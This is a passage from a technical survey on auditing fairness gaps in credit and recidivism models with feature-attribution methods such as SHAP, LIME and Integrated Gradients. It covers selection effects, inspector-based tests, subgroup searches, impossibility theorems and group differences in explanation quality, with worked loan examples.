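The LIME results barely changed with the fairness criterion. In California, the gap in true positive rates was 0.040, much smaller than the gap in positive predictions. But the LIME difference was 0.117 for true positives and 0.116 for all positive predictions. LIME was apparently measuring how the model responds to sex in general, not what produced either gap.

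For race, LIME and SHAP gave differences in opposite directions. On Adult, the model's rate of positive predictions was 9.9 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. The white-minus-Black difference in attribution to race was 0.002 with LIME and −0.092 with SHAP. Under SHAP, among people with positive predictions, race counted more in favour of Black people than white people, even though the overall gap favoured white people.

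Deleting sex from the Adult dataset moved its influence to other features. The SHAP attributions for marital status and relationship, which both correlate with sex, rose substantially and still favoured men. In the California and Louisiana data, sex correlates mainly with occupation. Deleting race from Adult barely changed the racial gap in positive predictions, which went from 0.099 to 0.102, but in the Louisiana data the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.155.

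Papanikou and colleagues also compared signed and absolute means, using LIME on the Adult dataset. The absolute means for sex were almost equal for women and men, but the signed means showed that sex mostly counted against women.

On Adult, sex changed more often in women's counterfactuals than in men's, by 43 percentage points. Marital status and relationship changed in almost every counterfactual for both sexes, so counting changes to these two features would show little difference between the groups. Papanikou and colleagues also measured how far people were from their counterfactuals. Black people were further away than white people in all nine comparisons, and women were further than men in seven of nine. DiCE could change any feature, including sex and race, so these distances describe the model, not steps a person could take.

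To check the explanations, Papanikou and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages for 500 people and recorded the fall in the predicted probability. All three methods did better than a random ranking, so the features they ranked highly do affect the predictions. But a feature can strongly affect the predictions for both groups without contributing to a gap between them.

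The main patterns also appeared with XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, and on COMPAS. In the COMPAS results, the protected attribute counted against men and African Americans, the groups with fewer favourable predictions. Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal attributions tend to accompany unequal outcomes. But every model they examined had unequal outcomes, so the study cannot show how often attributions would suggest a problem in a model with equal outcomes.

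### Explaining only the people with positive predictions

Averaging attributions only over people with positive predictions does not decompose the demographic parity difference, because everyone in that sample has the same decision and there is no gap between groups to divide. Selecting on predictions also distorts average attributions for scores, because applicants from a disadvantaged group need stronger features to get into the sample.

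In the earlier variation on the loan example, incomes are 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and both groups are split equally among 2, 3, 4 and 5 years of employment. At the cutoff of 1.45, applicants need 3 years to get a loan in group A and 5 in group B. The baseline is the average of all applicants, with an income of 55 and 3.5 years of employment. The table shows the differences in signed means, A minus B.

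| People explained | Income | Years employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Approved applicants only | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The first row correctly divides the score gap of 0.2. In the second, employment appears to favour group B, although it has the same distribution in both groups. Approved applicants average 4 years of employment in group A and 5 in group B, so their mean attributions to employment are +0.05 and +0.15. The lender's stricter approval standard for group B creates this difference.

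In this example, the selection leaves the attribution to income unchanged because everyone in a group has the same income. It would also leave the attribution to the protected attribute unchanged in a model that adds up the features' effects. In a random forest, the attribution to sex or race can vary with a person's other features, so selection can distort it too. This distortion may have contributed to the negative SHAP difference for race on Adult.

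An auditor who has explained separate samples of approved and refused applicants can correct for the selection by weighting each sample's mean attribution by the proportion of the group that was approved or refused. In group B, the average attribution to employment is +0.15 for a quarter of the applicants and −0.05 for the other three-quarters, so the weighted mean is zero, which is the correct value.

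The problem also affects error rates. The true positive rate depends on everyone with a favourable true outcome, including those the model wrongly refused. To divide a gap in this rate among the features, an auditor has to explain all of these people, as Begley and colleagues do, because explaining only the true positives leaves out those whose refusals produce the gap.

### Testing whether whole distributions differ

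Mougan and colleagues propose a test that can detect differences which averages miss. They define equal treatment as statistical independence between a person's full set of Shapley values and the protected attribute. If a model satisfies this, nobody can use its attributions to work out which group a person belongs to. The test tries to do exactly that:

1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on one of them. For a model already in use, the auditor can skip the training.
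2. Calculate Shapley values for the people in another part, and train a second model, the "inspector", to predict their group from these values.
3. Apply the inspector to the remaining part and calculate its AUC. This is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half.
4. Test whether the AUC is higher than 0.5, the value for guessing.

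By completeness, a person's attributions add up to their score minus a constant. So if the full set of attributions is independent of group membership, as equal treatment requires, both groups must have the same distribution of scores. But groups can have the same distribution of scores without equal treatment. In the case with opposing features, everyone has the same score, yet the attributions reveal the group perfectly.

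The guarantee does not cover models that use the protected attribute directly, because the inspector does not receive that attribute's attribution. Under the rule that gives 1.7 to group A and 1.3 to group B and ignores everything else, the marginal attributions for income and employment are all zero. The inspector then does no better than chance, and the model passes despite a difference of 0.4 between the groups. An auditor has to check for direct use separately.

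Mougan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data in which one of three features correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on that feature, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When it did not, the AUC stayed near 0.5 because the model had learned not to use the feature. An inspector that used the features instead of their attributions wrongly flagged the model in this second case.

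They then applied the test to models trained on US census data and compared pairs of racial groups. On the income task, the AUC was lowest for Black and mixed-race people (0.598, 95% confidence interval 0.586 to 0.610) and highest for Asian people and those the census classes as "other" (0.795). For randomly assigned groups it was 0.501. The table compares AUCs from attributions with those from the model's scores alone, averaged over repeated samples.

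| Prediction task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | Black and other | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |

In the last three rows, the groups' attributions differ even though their scores are almost indistinguishable. An auditor who looked only at the scores would miss this difference, but it is not necessarily unfair. A lender that applies the same weights to everyone fails this test whenever the groups differ on a feature it uses, so "unequal treatment" here does not mean that the lender applies different rules.

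The AUC also does not measure the size of a disparity. In the original loan example, the attributions separate the groups perfectly, so the AUC is 1. If the lender divided all its weights by 100, the score gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.004, but the AUC would still be 1.

To find the features responsible, Mougan and colleagues examine the inspector's coefficients. On the income task, these pointed to education as an important source of unequal treatment and to working hours as a lesser one. For a linear model with independent features, they show that the inspector's coefficient for feature i is approximately

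cov(Xᵢ, Z) / (βᵢ × var(Xᵢ))

where Z codes group membership and βᵢ is the model's weight on the feature. The coefficient is zero for features unrelated to the group, so it can identify which features are involved. But its size is a poor guide to their contributions. If the lender halves its weight on a feature, that feature's share of the score gap also halves, while the inspector's coefficient doubles. Signed means are better suited to measuring the contribution.

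The result also depends on the inspector. For one XGBoost model, the AUC was 0.634 with a decision tree as the inspector and 0.821 with logistic regression. A weak inspector can miss real differences, so an AUC near 0.5 does not prove equal treatment.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) pairs similar people from the two groups, then tests whether the two sets of attributions have different distributions. The test, described in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), measures the distance between the distributions, then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

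Pairing tests whether similar applicants from different groups get similar attributions, rather than which features produce the gap between the groups. Under the lender's original rule, two applicants with the same income and employment get the same attributions whatever their group. If the groups overlapped enough to form such pairs, the lender would pass this test and could still have a large gap. Popoola and Sheppard report that, in experiments with the method on eight real datasets, some models were fair in their outcomes but not in their attributions, and others showed the opposite pattern.

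### Searching for subgroups

Comparing groups by one characteristic, such as sex or race, can miss a problem that affects only people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a feature's attribution is −0.1 for young women and older men and +0.1 for older women and young men, and the four subgroups are equal in size. The mean signed attribution is then zero for women, men, young people and older people, even though the feature consistently counts against young women.

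*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) searches for such subgroups. It gives a hypothetical example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which schools steer bright students towards finance in the majority group and towards mathematics in a minority group. A model that selects finance students will find most of the bright students overall but miss those in the minority, because the same feature has a different meaning there.

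Their measure, the average feature importance disparity, is

|mean attribution in the subgroup − mean attribution in the whole dataset|

Because the subgroup is compared with the whole dataset, which includes the subgroup itself, the result depends on the subgroup's size. If the subgroup makes up a share p of the data, the disparity is (1 − p) times the difference between its mean and everyone else's. In the loan example, group A is half of the data, so the disparity for income is 0.1, half of the 0.2 difference between the groups. For a subgroup that makes up 3% of the data, the disparity is 97% of the difference.

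The number of possible combinations grows too quickly to check them all, so the search works as follows:

1. Choose a feature and calculate its attribution for everyone in the training data.
2. Set limits on the subgroup's size, such as 1% to 5% of the data.
3. Fit a linear rule that uses the protected attributes to pick out people with high attributions.
4. If the resulting subgroup is too large or too small, adjust a penalty and fit the rule again.
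5. Repeat the search for low attributions, and keep the subgroup of the right size with the largest disparity.
6. Measure the disparity again on data that played no part in the search.

Chang and colleagues prove that the search comes close to the best subgroup if step 3 always finds the best rule. In practice, they use linear regression for that step, and it is not guaranteed to find the best rule.

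The search covered four datasets, with COMPAS used for two prediction tasks. The table shows the largest disparities in SHAP values for four of the tasks. The subgroup column lists the protected attributes with the most weight in the subgroup membership rule. An attribute can count for or against membership.

| Prediction task | Feature | Subgroup defined mainly by | Share of data | Mean in dataset | Mean in subgroup |
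|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in Michigan | Education | Whether Asian American | 3% | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Age | Whether Asian American | 4% | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| Opening a bank account | Interbank interest rate | Marital status | 3% | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| School maths grades | Absences | Parents' status, urban home | 2% | −0.15 | −2.1 |

Combinations of attributes showed a larger disparity than any single attribute in about half of the comparisons, and a similar disparity in the rest.

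Some of the ratios make disparities look larger than they are. Using LIME, Chang and colleagues report that age was on average 225 times as important in one subgroup of the Michigan data as in the whole population, where the average was only −0.0007. A signed mean can be that close to zero even when the model uses age, because age raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others. For SHAP values, a mean near zero is normal when the baseline is the dataset itself. The absolute disparity, about 0.11 here, is more informative than the ratio.

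A large disparity in attributions does not necessarily mean the model is unfair to the subgroup. In the Michigan data, the subgroup with the education disparity received positive predictions 17 percentage points more often than the population as a whole. Chang and colleagues also used another algorithm to find the subgroups with the largest disparities in false positive rates. Those subgroups had smaller attribution disparities, such as 0.06 for age in COMPAS, compared with 0.4 in the subgroup their own method found. An auditor would therefore find different subgroups depending on which disparity they searched for.

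One COMPAS result shows how an auditor might follow up. The number of prior offences had an unusually large attribution in a subgroup of about 9% of the training data, mostly Native American and African American men. Accuracy was about 1% lower for this subgroup and the false positive rate about 1% higher. When Chang and colleagues trained a separate model for the subgroup, its false positive rate fell by 7.5% and its accuracy rose by 7%. They suggest the finding could also prompt research into whether policing affects how this group's prior offences enter the records.

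The search was tested on simulated data for 4,000 people. With no planted disparity, the largest disparity it found was 0.13. The effect of one feature, x₂, was then multiplied by 50 for older Hispanic people, who made up about 13% of the data. The search found disparities of 27.13 for Hispanic ethnicity, 10.6 for age and 1.78 for x₂, while the next largest was 0.03. The top subgroup included 64% of the older Hispanic people.

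The search therefore found the problem and most of the people affected, but it ranked the altered feature, x₂, third. The change had raised the subgroup's outcomes far above everyone else's, so ethnicity and age became strong predictors and received much of the attribution. An auditor who investigated only the top-ranked feature would have examined ethnicity instead of x₂.

### Sample size and uncertainty

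A difference between two groups' mean attributions can arise by chance if the auditor explains only a small sample of people. For signed means, the standard error of the difference is

√(s(A)²/n(A) + s(B)²/n(B))

where n is the number of people explained in each group and s is the standard deviation of their attributions. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval.

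With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin is 0.014, as large as the SHAP difference for sex that Papanikou and colleagues found on Adult. If the standard deviation were 0.1, an auditor would need about 390 people per group for the same margin. The LIME difference of 0.132 would be well outside the margin in either case. Papanikou and colleagues report significance scores for the gaps in predictions but not for the differences in attributions, so it is unclear whether the SHAP result for Adult differs from zero.

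Feature rankings are uncertain for the same reason. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) points out that a global SHAP value is an average over the people whose predictions the analyst chose to explain, so a different sample could change the ranking.

Each person's SHAP values can also contain estimation error, because software often samples the orders of features instead of evaluating all of them. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the 95% confidence interval for one value as the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√T, where T is the number of sampled estimates and σ is their standard deviation. Increasing T makes each person's SHAP values more precise but does not reduce the error from explaining too few people.

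Independent errors tend to cancel in a signed mean as the number of people grows, but not in an absolute mean, because dropping the signs makes every error around zero positive. If everyone's true attribution is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the absolute mean is about 0.04 however many people the auditor includes. If the estimates are noisier for one group, the extra noise can look like a difference in how the model treats the groups.

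An auditor also has to decide whether the finding is about the model or the world. If it is about a model already in use, the sampling errors described above are the main concern. Whitehouse and colleagues consider the harder case, in which an analyst wants to know how much a feature contributes to the true relationship between features and outcomes. The trained model only estimates that relationship, and its errors bias the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. Ordinary confidence intervals would be reliable only if the model were unrealistically accurate. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that correct for these errors and, for absolute values, smooth the sharp corner at zero that makes the usual statistical theory fail.

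Tests of distributions need enough people to train the inspector and then to evaluate it. In simulations, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that a test based on the inspector's AUC detected real differences more often than one based on its accuracy, especially when one group made up only 20% of the data. Small groups still make the AUC estimate less precise. In the commuting comparison between Asian and Black people, the AUC of 0.677 had a standard deviation of 0.052 across samples, compared with 0.004 for the income comparison between Asian people and the "other" group.

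Searching many subgroups and features adds another risk, because the largest difference found can be due to chance. Chang and colleagues address this by reporting disparities on test data. For SHAP, LIME and gradients, these were close to the disparities in the training data. The disparities were much less stable when importance was measured by a regression coefficient fitted separately to each subgroup. The school dataset has only 395 students, and half of the data went to testing, so a subgroup of 2% had about four students in the test set.

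## How a correct calculation can still name the wrong features

A larger sample makes a group's average attribution more precise, but an auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If they read that income contributes 0.2 to a score gap, they may assume that raising incomes would raise scores. That does not necessarily follow from an IG or SHAP attribution, even when the calculation is exact and the baseline is sensible.

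### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, examines how much an attribution reveals about a model's behaviour near one person's data, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The results apply to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and is also linear. If F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), a linear method gives each feature the attribution that its own function would get alone, even if the functions are curved.

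Both properties hold for IG and for SHAP with marginal treatment of absent features. Sarpong and Commey confirm them for TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for decision trees, and for KernelSHAP, a sampling method, as the number of samples grows without limit. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

For a model that adds up separate functions, the two properties leave only one possible answer:

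attribution of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The attribution depends on the model's output for the person and for the baseline, not on its slope at either point. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, and an applicant has an income of 60 where the baseline is 50. The table shows four possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| Model | Score at 50 | At 55 | At 60 | At 65 | Attribution to income | Effect of 5 more income |
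|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Plateau | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Peak | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Dip | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 | +0.1 |

Income has the same attribution in the steady, plateau and peak models, but earning more helps the applicant in the steady model, does nothing in the plateau model and hurts in the peak model. The steady and dip models are identical for incomes between 55 and 65, yet their attributions differ. Bilodeau and colleagues draw similar curves for a baseline spread evenly over a range, so the problem does not come from using a single baseline point.

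Suppose an auditor has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with income. The attribution is 0.2 for both the steady and peak models, so the auditor has to treat them alike. An auditor who answers "rises" with probability 0.7 is right about the steady model 70% of the time and about the peak model 30% of the time. These two accuracy rates add up to 100% whatever probability the auditor uses, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution.

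The theorem generalises this argument. Call one possible behaviour the null hypothesis and another the alternative. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the same for the alternative. For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than random guessing. To prove it, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the behaviour they want near the applicant and change the model's slope further away until the baseline average produces the attribution they want. This requires two assumptions. Some of the baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models has to be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

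The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not imply that attributions are wrong half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages for much simpler models. One example is F(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If a is 1, the output rises with x at that point, but with a baseline split equally between 0.8 and −0.8, the attribution is −0.64, which has the wrong sign. With the same baseline, the sign is wrong for about 31% of the values of a drawn from that distribution. In the family of models they consider, the figure is always between 25% and 50%.

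They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher when the feature was above its original value or below it, and whether the output changed by an unusually large amount. Predictions of these results based on SHAP and IG were about as accurate as random guessing in almost all of the experiments. On some tabular tasks, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

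These tests measure the effects of small changes, whereas IG and SHAP compare a person with a baseline that may be far away. This helps explain why marginal SHAP values did well in the LendingClub experiment by Chen and colleagues, who set applicants' features to the average. That is much closer to the comparison SHAP makes than a small change would be.

### What the theorem implies for a group gap

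The theorem is about one person's attributions, but averaging them over a group does not recover the missing information. Suppose everyone in group A has an income of 60, everyone in group B has an income of 50, and the lender uses one of the four models above.

| Model | Score gap | Share attributed to income | Gap if group B had 55 | Gap if group B had 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
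| Plateau | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Dip | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In every row, the share equals the gap, and the theorem does not change that. The gap would also close if group B had group A's incomes. More generally, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's share is how much the average score gap would shrink if group B had group A's distribution of that feature.

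Predicting the effect of a partial change requires evidence beyond the attribution. Raising group B's income by 5 halves the gap in the steady model, closes it in the plateau model, reverses it in the peak model, and creates a gap in the dip model, which had none. A lender planning to help group B's applicants raise their incomes a little could not tell from the attribution which of these effects to expect.

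The theorem does not apply to some claims about features. In a linear model such as the original loan rule, the slope is the same everywhere, so the attribution indicates the direction of any change. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable in any model that has one. A yes-or-no feature such as sex has no range of nearby values, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The proof also does not cover conditional SHAP values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for them.

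### Credit for a feature that has no effect

Yes-or-no features can mislead in another way. Suppose a lender's model uses only home ownership and permanent employment, and all four combinations are equally common in the baseline.

| | Permanent job | No permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Not a homeowner | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The average score is 0.9 and a homeowner with a permanent job scores 1.0, so the attribution divides 0.1 between the two features. Home ownership raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1.0 if it is added first, and lowers it from 1.1 to 1.0 if it is added second. These effects average to zero, so employment gets the whole 0.1, even though homeowners score 1.0 with or without a permanent job.

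The same arithmetic can show group disparities for two features when neither feature causes one. Suppose everyone in both groups owns a home, and everyone in group A but nobody in group B has a permanent job. All of them score 1.0. In group A, the attributions are 0 for home ownership and 0.1 for employment, and in group B they are 0.2 and −0.1. The group differences are −0.2 for home ownership and +0.2 for employment, which correctly add up to a gap of zero. From these, an auditor might wrongly report that employment favours group A and home ownership offsets it, although home ownership is the same in both groups and employment affects nobody's score. A baseline drawn only from these two groups would give attributions of zero for both features.

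Researchers who study explanations with formal logic call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. For the homeowner above, ownership alone guarantees a score of 1.0, so it is relevant and employment is not. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of yes-or-no features, starting at four, some model gives a relevant feature a SHAP value of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more examples for classification and regression.

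These results show that such errors are possible, but not how often they occur. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacing the function v that the Shapley calculation divides among the features. With this change, some of the known mismatches disappeared in tests on small decision trees and other simple classifiers. Larger tests were impractical because they would require exact SHAP values for complex models.

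### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task precisely and then run the model on the changes that matter. If a lender wants to know whether an extra 5 of income would narrow the gap, it can add 5 to the income of everyone in group B, rescore them and compare the average scores. In the example, this distinguishes all four models.

A broader question needs more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a single feature affects the output anywhere within a range of width δ. The auditor picks n values at random from the range and checks whether the output changes. If the output cannot change by more than L for each unit of the feature, and the true effect reaches at least ε somewhere in the range, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting it as

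1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This test never gives a false positive. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and the same values, detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Direct queries show how the current model responds to edited records. These records have to describe possible applicants, so a lender that raises the income in a record may also have to adjust the debt-to-income ratio.

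### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility*, the source of the earlier zip code example, proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every feature, with no ties, not that the attributions add up. SHAP can be correct for every model and still rank the features differently, because the models rely on them to different degrees.

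Another of its examples is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and with two correlated features like these, the stated reason can depend on the random seed used in training. When the correlation was 0.9, 28% of the reasons changed from one model to another. The figure was zero at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 but 20% at 0.3, so a high correlation is not a reliable warning sign by itself. A clear difference in the features' true effects can stabilise the ranking, but the paper's simulations differ on how large it must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one simulation and zero in another.

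A survey in the paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it meant reporting ties between features that could not be separated using the data. These rankings measure importance for predictions, so the figures do not show how often the largest contributor to a group gap would change.

### Looking for an unknown problem

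An auditor who suspects a particular proxy can check it directly, so attributions would be most useful for finding proxies that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions can do this with image models. A spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

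They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the model could learn to recognise the class by that signal. To confirm that it had, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class. In their comparison models, fewer than 10% moved for each of the three signals.

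They then compared the maps from IG and three gradient-based methods. The similarity score they used is below 0.1 for unrelated images, and they treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for IG and the hospital tag.

| What they compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from a model that relies on the tag, and the tag itself | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
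| Map from a model that ignores the tag, and the tag itself | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Maps from the two models for images without a tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The attributions usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. For dogs, the scores were almost equal in the two cases, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a model relied on it when it did not. Guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, matched the tag most closely when the model used it, scoring 0.76 to 0.88, but it also scored 0.61 to 0.81 when the model did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on background blur.

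The last row simulates an auditor who does not know about the tag and has no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods could not reveal the problem in this situation. A map of an untagged image cannot point to the tag. The low scores show that the two models' maps differed, but an auditor seldom has a sound version of the same model for comparison.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or just the model's predictions. Of the three, only SmoothGrad was a feature attribution method. TCAV measures how much a prediction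 depends on a concept the user names, and influence functions pick out the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Defective model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

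SmoothGrad made participants more cautious about the defective model, but their median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Knowing what to look for did not lower it further. Only participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the defective model. The study did not test IG or SHAP with users.

It also covered only images. In a table of loan applications, every feature has a name, so a column is harder to overlook than a blurred background. But a reader may still not recognise what the column stands for. In SHAP's simulation, for example, the proxy for sex was a purchase score for one brand, and the score's name alone would not alert an auditor.

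Later research has not settled how much attributions help people find such problems. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies of attribution maps for images, concludes that the maps are valuable for detecting bias. But it warns of confirmation bias, since experts sometimes stopped looking for errors once a few examples had suggested one. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that the maps helped people with machine-learning experience choose between models or predict how the models would behave, though its sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

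Research on the detection methods themselves mostly supports Adebayo and colleagues' view that knowing the signal in advance helps. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch at a known location in training images and found that attributions concentrated on it more as it became more common. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that such signals, especially complex ones, remain difficult to find with standard attribution tools, and that deciding whether a feature is spurious takes knowledge of the field.

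Even experts sometimes cannot see the feature a model uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) points out that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays and brain scans in which people cannot see it. The paper proposes replacing visual inspection of attributions with an automated statistical comparison to find image regions linked to the protected attribute.

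### When explanations are better for one group

A comparison of attributions between groups also assumes that they describe the model equally well for both. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested this on text. They used five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and three tasks:

- Identify the gender in a sentence, using pairs that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". One dataset asked about the whole sentence and another only about its subject.
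- Decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype, again using pairs that differ only in gender.
- Predict reoffending from COMPAS records rewritten as text.

They explained the predictions with six methods, including IG, SHAP and LIME, and measured the quality of each explanation in seven ways. Four measure faithfulness, or how well the attributions reflect what the model uses. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the words with the highest attributions, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. The "soft" versions of both hide part of each word's numerical representation instead of deleting whole words. Two measure complexity by how many words share the attribution and how unequally they share it. The last measures robustness by the largest change in the attributions that a slight change to the input can cause.

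For each measure, they tested whether male and female inputs had different scores. They also calculated an effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by a combined standard deviation:

d = (male average − female average) / √((male variance + female variance)/2)

Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and 54.8% also had an effect size of at least 0.2 in either direction. Chance alone would produce significant differences in about 5%. The proportion with an effect of at least 0.2 was 49% for IG, 57% for LIME and 59% for SHAP, so the problem occurred with all three methods.

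The results depended heavily on the measure. The soft faithfulness measures differed significantly in more than 95% of runs on the gender task, but in less than 40% on COMPAS and less than 20% on stereotypes. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed significantly in 63% of runs on COMPAS and 71.5% on stereotypes. These ordinary measures delete whole words, which produces text unlike anything in the training data and may explain some of the differences.

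Dhaini and colleagues also checked whether biased training data could be causing the disparities. They trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the gender sentences, which are perfectly balanced, and more than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparities.

That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the scores differ. In the gender task, the model has to predict the group itself. A model could label a sentence female if it contains a word such as "she" and label everything else male. Deleting "she" would then change the prediction, but deleting "he" would not. Comprehensiveness would differ by gender even if the attributions described the model perfectly, and balanced training data would not prevent this. The stereotype task has a similar problem because switching the gender in a sentence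 also switches the correct answer. Dhaini and colleagues observe that the direction of the faithfulness differences depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

COMPAS is closer to a real audit, but its male and female defendants also differ in other ways, such as number of prior offences. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce the disparities, partly because RoBERTa, the largest, showed fewer on COMPAS. However, RoBERTa's true positive rate there was 0 and its true negative rate was 1, so it made the same prediction for everyone. Its explanations on COMPAS are therefore a poor test of whether size helps, because the model barely responded to its input.

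Similar concerns apply to tabular data and written explanations. Dhaini and colleagues cite three earlier studies of disparities in explanation quality on tabular data, including one on how small samples and model complexity affect these disparities. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of language models' written reasons for their decisions also varies by demographic group, although the paper's faithfulness measure is only a rough proxy for the models' actual reasoning.

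An audit could be distorted if attributions are less accurate for one group than for another. In the original loan example, with the average of all applicants as the baseline, suppose the attributions are accurate for group A, but an estimation error in group B moves 0.05 of the attribution from income to employment.

| | Income | Years employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
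| Group B, correct | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Group B, estimated | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| Correct difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Estimated difference | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Employment now appears to contribute much more to the gap than income, although the two contribute equally. The total is still correct, so checking that the attributions add up to the gap would not reveal the error. Computing attributions for more people would not remove the error either, because it has the same direction for everyone in group B.

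Differences in complexity can mislead an auditor who compares only the top few features in each group. If attributions are concentrated on three features in one group and spread over ten in the other, a feature can drop off the second group's list even though it affects scores there no less than in the first group. Dhaini and colleagues recommend checking explanation quality separately for each subgroup. A difference between subgroups is a reason to investigate, since it may come from the model's behaviour instead of an error in the attributions. Popoola and Sheppard note that developers can also manipulate models or explanations so that the attributions hide discrimination.

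## Testing whether attributions track unfairness

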